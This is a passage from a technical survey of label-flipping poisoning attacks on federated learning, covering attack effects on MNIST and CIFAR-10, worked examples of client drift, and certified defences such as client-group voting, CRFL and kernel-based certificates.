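if the classes are equally common and malicious clients relabel every source example. Here $\alpha$ is the share of malicious clients and $r$ is how many times they count each relabelled example in training. Ordinary flipping has $r=1$, so 5 malicious clients out of 50 give $\beta=0.09$. With $r=5$, which goes slightly beyond changing labels, the same 5 clients give $\beta=0.33$.

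They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. With $r=5$, it was:

| Malicious clients out of 50 | MNIST, all classes | MNIST, target class | CIFAR-10, all classes | CIFAR-10, target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 18.6 | 52.9 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 23.0 | 53.4 | 98.7 |

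As with classifiers, the overall measure barely changed while performance on the attacked class got much worse. A defender who monitored each class separately would have noticed the change, at least in these experiments.

Shah and Ghosh argue that the attack is inherently hard to detect. They prove that for small $\beta$, the poisoned class moves towards the source class in proportion to $\beta$, while its divergence from the real target class grows only with $\beta^2$. Their measurements don't support this very well. With ordinary flips on FEMNIST, 5 malicious clients raised the estimated divergence from the target class, which should have changed little, from 0.38 to 39.9, while the estimated divergence from the source class, which should have fallen, rose slightly. With 10 malicious clients, the estimated divergence from the target class was lower, at 23.0.

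The mixture formula also assumes that FedAvg learns from the pooled examples of all clients. This is a reasonable first approximation, but it ignores any effect of local training and averaging.

### Pooled and federated training on the same flips

Training the same network on the same flipped labels, once on pooled data and once with FedAvg, would isolate that effect. Neither Tolpegin and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues did this. Tolpegin and colleagues did train their CIFAR-10 network on pooled data, but only without an attack. It reached 79.9% accuracy on pooled data and 78.3% with FedAvg, so FedAvg lowered accuracy only slightly when no labels were flipped.

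Some indirect evidence suggests that FedAvg makes flipped labels more harmful. With 40% malicious clients, about 40% of the training airplanes are labelled as birds, and the federated network lost 73 points of airplane recall. A learner that followed the majority label would still recognise most airplanes, because 60% are labelled correctly and the clean network rarely confused the two classes. In the *BadLabel* experiments, by contrast, ordinary training on pooled CIFAR-10 with 40% random flips still ended at about 65% accuracy.

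However, these experiments used different networks and training schedules. Random flips also spread the false labels over nine classes, whereas the airplane attack puts them all in one, which makes it harder for correct labels to outnumber them. Some of the 73-point loss might therefore occur with pooled data too.

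## Which centralised results hold under federated averaging

In one special case, federated averaging produces the same model as pooled training on the same flipped labels, so every centralised result about the damage from flips also holds. Real federated training differs from this case in several ways, each of which invalidates different results.

### One full-batch step from every client

Suppose every client takes part in every round and makes a single gradient step of size $\eta$ on its whole dataset. Client $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ examples, so it sends back

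$$\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{n_k}\sum_{i\in k}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t).$$

The server gives this model the weight $n_k/n$. The factor $n_k$ cancels, and the weighted average is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t),$$

which is a gradient step on the pooled data. If both methods start from the same parameters, they stay identical in every later round. The derivation doesn't need convexity, so it holds for deep networks too, and it doesn't matter how the data are divided among the clients.

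Flipping a label changes one term in the sum, whichever client holds the example, so a set of flips found by alfa would do exactly the same damage as in pooled training.

In the set-up of Tolpegin and colleagues, 50 clients each hold 1,000 randomly assigned CIFAR-10 images. If five malicious clients relabel all their dogs as cats, they change about 100 labels each. In the one-step case, those 500 mislabelled images make up 1% of the examples used to compute every update.

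The server also needs the true dataset sizes. The survey by Xie and colleagues describes an attack in which a client overstates how many examples it has. If the five malicious clients each claimed 10,000 images, their updates would have 53% of the weight in the average.

### Several local steps

Clients usually take many steps before the server averages their models. After its first step, a client computes gradients at its own parameters instead of the shared ones, and its model moves towards the best fit for its own data. This movement is called client drift. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *CRFL* that with more local steps, a poisoned client's model moves further from the one honest training would have produced.

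A small example shows how drift changes the effect of flipped labels. A classifier predicts the sign of $wx$ and trains with the loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$. The honest client has an example at $x=2$ with label $+1$ and one at $x=-2$ with label $-1$. The malicious client has an example at $x=1$, whose label it has flipped from $+1$ to $-1$, and one at $x=-1$, whose label it has flipped from $-1$ to $+1$. Any positive $w$ classifies all four inputs correctly.

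The honest client's data fit best at $w=0.5$ and the malicious client's at $w=-1$. With a step size of 0.1, each local step multiplies a client's distance from its own best value by 0.6 for the honest client and 0.9 for the malicious one. Federated averaging settles where the two pulls cancel:

| Local steps per round | Final $w$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.04 |
| 7 | −0.02 |
| 10 | −0.09 |
| Very many | −0.25 |

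With one local step per round, federated averaging reaches the same solution as pooled training and the two flipped labels cause no errors, but with seven or more steps they reverse the classifier. In pooled training, the honest client has more influence because its larger inputs produce larger gradients. With many local steps, each client reaches its own best value, and the server gives the two values equal weight.

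If the malicious client is the one with the larger inputs, every figure in the table changes sign. Pooled training then fails, but training with seven local steps succeeds. Local steps can therefore make flips either more or less harmful, even for a convex loss.

Experiments support this. *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (2024) compared seven kinds of model, including a support vector classifier and two types of deep network. For the same overall percentage of flipped labels, some models performed better when a few clients flipped many labels each, and others when many clients flipped a few each. In the one-step case, the way flipped labels were distributed among clients wouldn't matter.

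Averaging can also dilute the effect of one client's flipped labels, and El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini (2025) use this in *Poison to Detect* to monitor the server. A client deliberately flips a few of its own labels, trains on them, and compares how well its own model and the averaged model reproduce the false labels. If the averaged model does nearly as well, the server has probably given that client too much weight. When the server targeted a single client, this test and two similar ones detected this within one or two rounds, with F1 scores of up to 0.7 (a perfect detector scores 1).

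### Sampled clients

Now suppose the server picks 5 of the 50 clients at random for each round. At least one malicious client then takes part in 42% of rounds, and exactly one in 35%. When there is exactly one, it has 20% of the weight in the average, and its 100 false labels make up 2% of the round's 5,000 labels and 20% of those on dogs.

If each sampled client makes one full-batch step and all datasets are the same size, the expected update is still the pooled gradient, so sampling adds noise but no bias. However, the share of flipped labels varies about ten times as much when the server samples whole clients as when it draws images at random from the pool. In a random batch of 5,000 images, the share has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.13 percentage points. With client sampling, the standard deviation is 1.3 points.

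When clients take several local steps, the expected update no longer equals the pooled gradient, and a malicious client's accumulated drift enters the average with a weight of 20%. The final model then depends on which clients took part in the last rounds, as Tolpegin and colleagues observed. This is a problem for exact certificates, which assume that a given set of labels always produces the same classifier. A server could fix its selection of clients in advance, but phones that go offline would disrupt the schedule.

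### Heterogeneous data

Uneven data across clients make no difference when every client takes part in each round and takes only one step. They matter when clients take several steps, because training on different data makes the local models diverge, and when the server samples clients, because a round may include no client with examples of dogs.

Label flips also make the clients' data uneven. In the example, the server distributes the images at random, but after the flips five clients have no images labelled "dog" and twice as many labelled "cat" as each of the other clients.

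Attacks on rare inputs depend heavily on which clients hold those inputs. Xie and colleagues' survey describes an "edge-case" attack on the tail of the data distribution. It works best when the attacker has most of the rare examples. As honest clients hold more of these examples, their updates erase the attack's effect.

### Checking the premises

Most of the earlier results assume something about who can see the data or how training works:

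| Result for pooled data | What it needs | Under federated averaging |
|---|---|---|
| $2\eta$ error floor | Nothing from the learner | Holds |
| Best flips against an SVM | All inputs and labels | The attacker sees only its own clients' data |
| Nearest-neighbour relabelling | All labels and distances | The server has neither |
| Randomised smoothing | Honest noise on every label | Holds if clients add the noise honestly |
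| SS-DPA | Each flip reaches one voter | Fails, because averaging spreads every flip |
| Kernel certificates | Kernel values for all pairs and a known training outcome | The server has no cross-client kernel values |

The error floor still holds under federated averaging because it applies to any learner, however the data are stored. The matching guarantee that a learner can get its error close to $2\eta$ doesn't carry over, because federated averaging doesn't search for the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements with the training labels.

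For attacks, the missing data matter less than the table suggests. A client receives the current global model whenever it takes part, which a centralised attacker usually can't count on. Take the one-step case and consider only the last layer. Relabelling an image with features $h$ from class $y$ to class $z$ adds $(\eta/n)h$ to the weights of class $z$ and subtracts it from those of class $y$. If $g_c$ is the gradient of the loss on clean data with respect to the weights of class $c$, the flip raises that loss by approximately

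$$\frac{\eta}{n}\,(g_z-g_y)^\top h.$$

The attacker can estimate $g_y$ and $g_z$ from its own images before flipping anything. The effects of different flips add up, so for one round the attacker only needs to rank its images by this score.

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) studies an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels, and only in the examples it can write to. Optimised flips consistently did more damage than random flips with the same budget. The paper derives the attack only for the plain average, but in experiments it also worked on neural networks and against the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. An attacker can therefore be effective without write access to the whole dataset, although the strongest attack would require it.

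Sanitisation fares worse under federated averaging. Each client could relabel its own data by nearest neighbours, but a malicious client would skip this step. Relabelling might not help even if the attacker had only tampered with the labels on an honest person's phone. All 100 dogs on that phone are now labelled as cats, so the nearest neighbours of a mislabelled dog are mostly other dogs with the same false label. In the pooled data, 90% of dogs still have the right label and would probably outvote the rest.

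In theory, randomised smoothing still works under federated averaging. Its closed-form certificate holds for any training method, including one that samples clients at random, provided every device adds the random label flips. But the shortcut that avoids retraining needs a linear classifier and access to all the features. Without it, the server has to repeat the whole federated training for each draw of the noise, which rules out large certified radii.

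Another difficulty is that certificates for pooled data are stated in numbers of flipped labels, while an attacker in a federation gains control of labels one client at a time. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, object that one malicious client can poison any number of its own examples. In the running example, each client can flip up to 1,000 labels, so five can flip up to 5,000. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* reports non-trivial certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 only for budgets up to 1,000 flips, using pooled data and fixed features.

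### Voting over groups of clients

Cao, Jia and Gong certify against a number of malicious clients instead. Their method trains many separate models, each by ordinary federated averaging on $k$ randomly chosen clients, and predicts by majority vote. If $m$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, the share of possible groups with at least one of them is

$$s=1-\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

In the worst case, all those groups switch from the leading class to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe as long as the leading class's share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by more than $2s$.

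If 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious and each group has 10 clients, about 18% of groups contain a malicious client, so a lead of more than 37 percentage points is safe. In this setting, Cao and colleagues certified correct predictions for 88% of MNIST test images. They trained 500 models, because training one for every possible group is infeasible, and their results hold with 99.9% confidence.

Certified accuracy dropped to zero at 61 malicious clients because, even when all 500 models agree on an image's label, that label's guaranteed lead is only about 94 points after allowing for sampling error. That lead is enough to certify the result against at most 60 malicious clients. Larger groups improve accuracy when there is no attack but lower this maximum, because each group is more likely to include a malicious client.

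Strongly heterogeneous data weakened the guarantee only moderately. When 90% of each digit's images went to one-tenth of the clients, certified accuracy with 10 malicious clients was 83%.

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a version with disjoint groups. The server assigns clients to groups by hashing their user IDs, which nobody can change after registering. One malicious client can then change only one vote, so the SS-DPA formula applies with clients in place of labels. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, this version certified 81% of MNIST images against 100 malicious clients.

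Those 100 clients hold about 6,000 images, a tenth of the training set, and the certificate holds whatever labels the clients give them. By comparison, the largest budget for SS-DPA on MNIST was 645 flips. But flipping one label on each of 100 clients uses up the same allowance as flipping all 6,000 of their labels, so a client certificate covers far fewer flips when they are spread thinly across clients than when they are concentrated in a few.

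Levine and Feizi's DPA with 50 parts corresponds to one client per group, so it gives an idea of what to expect for the 50 clients with CIFAR-10 images. It certified half the test images against 9 changed examples. The certificate already assumes that one changed example can change the vote of the model trained on that part, so it also holds against 9 malicious clients out of 50. With one client per group, though, the clients no longer learn from one another.

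Both voting methods also cover doctored updates, a broader threat than label flipping. Cao, Jia and Gong give plain federated averaging a certified accuracy of zero with a single malicious client, because that client may send any parameters. This result doesn't show that one client could have the same effect by flipping labels.

The disjoint version can require little extra work from clients, because each client trains for only one model, and FLCert calculates that the total communication can equal that of ordinary federated averaging. Accuracy without an attack falls because each model learns from only a few clients. The server also has to run hundreds of models for every prediction.

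### Noise on the averaged model

CRFL, short for certifiably robust federated learning, trains only one model. After each round, the server scales the averaged parameters down if their Euclidean norm exceeds a limit $\rho_t$, then adds Gaussian noise to them, except in the last round. To make predictions, CRFL creates many noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote among them, using the same copies for every test input.

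CRFL gives each test input a radius and certifies that its prediction stays the same if the changes to the training data are smaller than that radius. The guarantee resembles the one for noisy labels. Poisoned and clean training lead to two distributions over models, and the final vote can differ only if the distributions are far enough apart. If the attack ends and everyone then trains on clean data, each further round of noise makes the two distributions harder to tell apart.

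The certificate allows changes to labels as well as inputs, so it covers label flips in principle, but its threat model is narrow. It assumes that the malicious clients all poison their data in the same single round, when they may also scale up their updates, and train honestly before and after. An ordinary label-flipping client breaks this assumption because it uses its false labels whenever the server selects it. Cao and colleagues add that a limit on the size of the changes means little when a malicious client can alter its data as much as it wants.

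In return, CRFL avoids training hundreds of models, and the server needs only the average of the updates, so secure aggregation can hide the individual ones. The noise lowers accuracy. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against its own backdoor attack. Noise large enough to cover the whole trigger stopped the attack but greatly reduced accuracy.

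### When the plain average is the better rule

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the plain average used in federated averaging can be a better defence against label flips than a robust aggregator.

In their setting, every worker sends one gradient (or a running average of its gradients) in every round, and all datasets are the same size. A share $\delta$ of the workers have false labels but otherwise follow the protocol. Let $f$ be the average loss of the honest workers. Two distances matter:

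- $\xi$ is the greatest distance between an honest worker's gradient and $\nabla f$, so it measures how heterogeneous the data are.
- $A$ is the greatest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and $\nabla f$.

The plain average gives the poisoned gradients a total weight of $\delta$, so it differs from $\nabla f$ by at most $\delta A$. A robust aggregator instead bounds its error in terms of the honest workers, differing from $\nabla f$ by at most $\rho\xi$, where $\rho$ depends on the rule. When at most a third of the workers are poisoned, no rule can have a $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$.

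Peng and colleagues prove that training then reaches a point where the squared length of $\nabla f$ is, on average over the rounds, of order

$$\delta^2A^2\ \text{ for the plain average}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\rho^2\xi^2\ \text{ for a robust aggregator},$$

plus terms that vanish with more rounds. The loss has to be smooth and bounded below, and the random variation in each worker's gradients has to be limited, but the loss needn't be convex. They also prove that no method that treats all workers alike can guarantee less than order $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$.

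The argument depends on $A$ being finite. For a softmax classifier (multi-class logistic regression), the gradient from one example is at most twice as long as its feature vector, whatever its label. This limits the effect of false labels, whereas doctored updates can be arbitrarily large. If each honest worker has examples of only one class, $\xi$ is about as large as $A$, and the plain average matches the lower bound for any $\delta$.

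By the same formulas, a robust aggregator can have a better guarantee than the plain average. With 10% of workers poisoned, the smallest possible $\rho$ is 0.125, and an aggregator that achieved it would have the better guarantee whenever $\xi<0.8A$. At $\xi=0.1A$, its limit on the squared gradient would be 64 times lower than the plain average's. When workers have similar data, honest updates agree closely, so a robust rule can recognise the poisoned ones.

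The title slightly overstates what the theorems establish. The theorems compare upper bounds, and for small $\delta$ the bounds for the trimmed mean and another rule, FABA, are of the same order as the plain average's. They therefore show that the plain average is close to the best possible on very heterogeneous data, but they don't show that the other rules do worse.

In the experiments they did do worse. Peng and colleagues used 10 workers, one of them poisoned. It either relabelled digit $b$ as $9-b$ or gave each image the class that the current global model considered least likely, which needs only the worker's own data and the model it receives. The comparison covered softmax regression and a small network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

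| Division of the data | Softmax regression | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Plain average clearly worst | Nearly all rules close to the result without an attack |
| Mildly uneven | FABA and LFighter best | All good on MNIST; plain average, FABA and LFighter best on CIFAR-10 |
| One class per worker | Plain average best | Plain average best, trimmed mean fails |

With one class per worker, every rule inevitably fell short of the accuracy without an attack, because only the poisoned worker had training images of its class, and their labels were wrong. The plain average probably did best because it kept learning the other nine classes, while robust rules discarded honest workers for being unusual. Li and colleagues' experiment seems to have had the same problem, since robust rules failed to recognise digits that nobody had attacked.

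When workers use their full datasets and send plain gradients, this setting is the case with one local step, so the result for the plain average also applies to pooled training. The result doesn't cover several local steps or sampled clients. We can infer little about any single class from a small gradient of the average loss, so a model could satisfy the theorem and still mistake most dogs for cats.

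### Kernels for federated training

In 2021, Huang and colleagues introduced FL-NTK, which uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to analyse federated averaging. *Factor-Assisted Federated Learning for Personalized Optimization with Heterogeneous Data* (2023) describes the NTK as a common tool for proving that federated training converges. Convergence does not protect against flipped labels, because a wide network that fits all its training labels also fits the false ones. The proofs can also require very wide networks. *Neural Tangent Kernel Empowered Federated Learning* (2021), which proposes a different training scheme, requires a width that grows faster than the square of the number of examples. For 5,000 examples, that is at least 25 million units, before multiplying by a constant and a factor that depends on the kernel.

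The kernel view does reveal something about certificates. Take an infinitely wide network with the squared loss. One local step on client $k$ changes the score of any input $x$ by

$$-\frac{\eta}{n_k}\sum_{i\in k}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\Theta(x,x_i).$$

The labels enter linearly, and they still do after more local steps and after averaging. If all scores start at zero, the final score is therefore $\sum_i a_i y_i$, where the weights $a_i$ depend on the inputs, the step size and which clients took part in which round, but not on the labels. The exact certificate for kernel regression requires only these properties, so its sorting argument also works for federated averaging with any number of local steps.

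It can also give the number of clients whose labels can be flipped without changing the prediction. Suppose the contributions $a_iy_i$ to a positive score are 3, 2 and $-1$ on one client, 1, 1 and 1 on another, and 2, 2 and 0 on a third, for a total of 11. Flipping the labels that contribute 3 and 2 on the first client lowers the score to 1, and flips on either of the other clients lower it less. No set of flips on a single client can therefore change the prediction, but flips on two clients can. If the flipped labels can be on any client, changing the prediction takes at least three flips.

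If every client takes part, the kernel matrix is invertible, and training continues until the network fits every label, federated averaging gives the same result as pooled kernel regression with $\lambda=0$, however many local steps the clients take. Local steps mattered in the example with the single weight $w$ because no value of $w$ could fit all the labels. However, $\lambda=0$ gives weak protection, since the large radii in the kernel regression experiments came from strong regularisation.

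A server couldn't compute this certificate in practice, because the weights depend on kernel values between images on different clients. The calculation also doesn't cover ordinary finite networks or clients that don't follow the protocol.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a certificate against label flips for federated averaging itself. Recent work concentrates on screening clients' updates. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) describes two methods, FLGT and FLAURA. FLGT compares clients' last-layer updates and rescales the suspicious ones, while FLAURA combines trust scores with outright exclusion. Heterogeneous data remain a difficulty for screening too.
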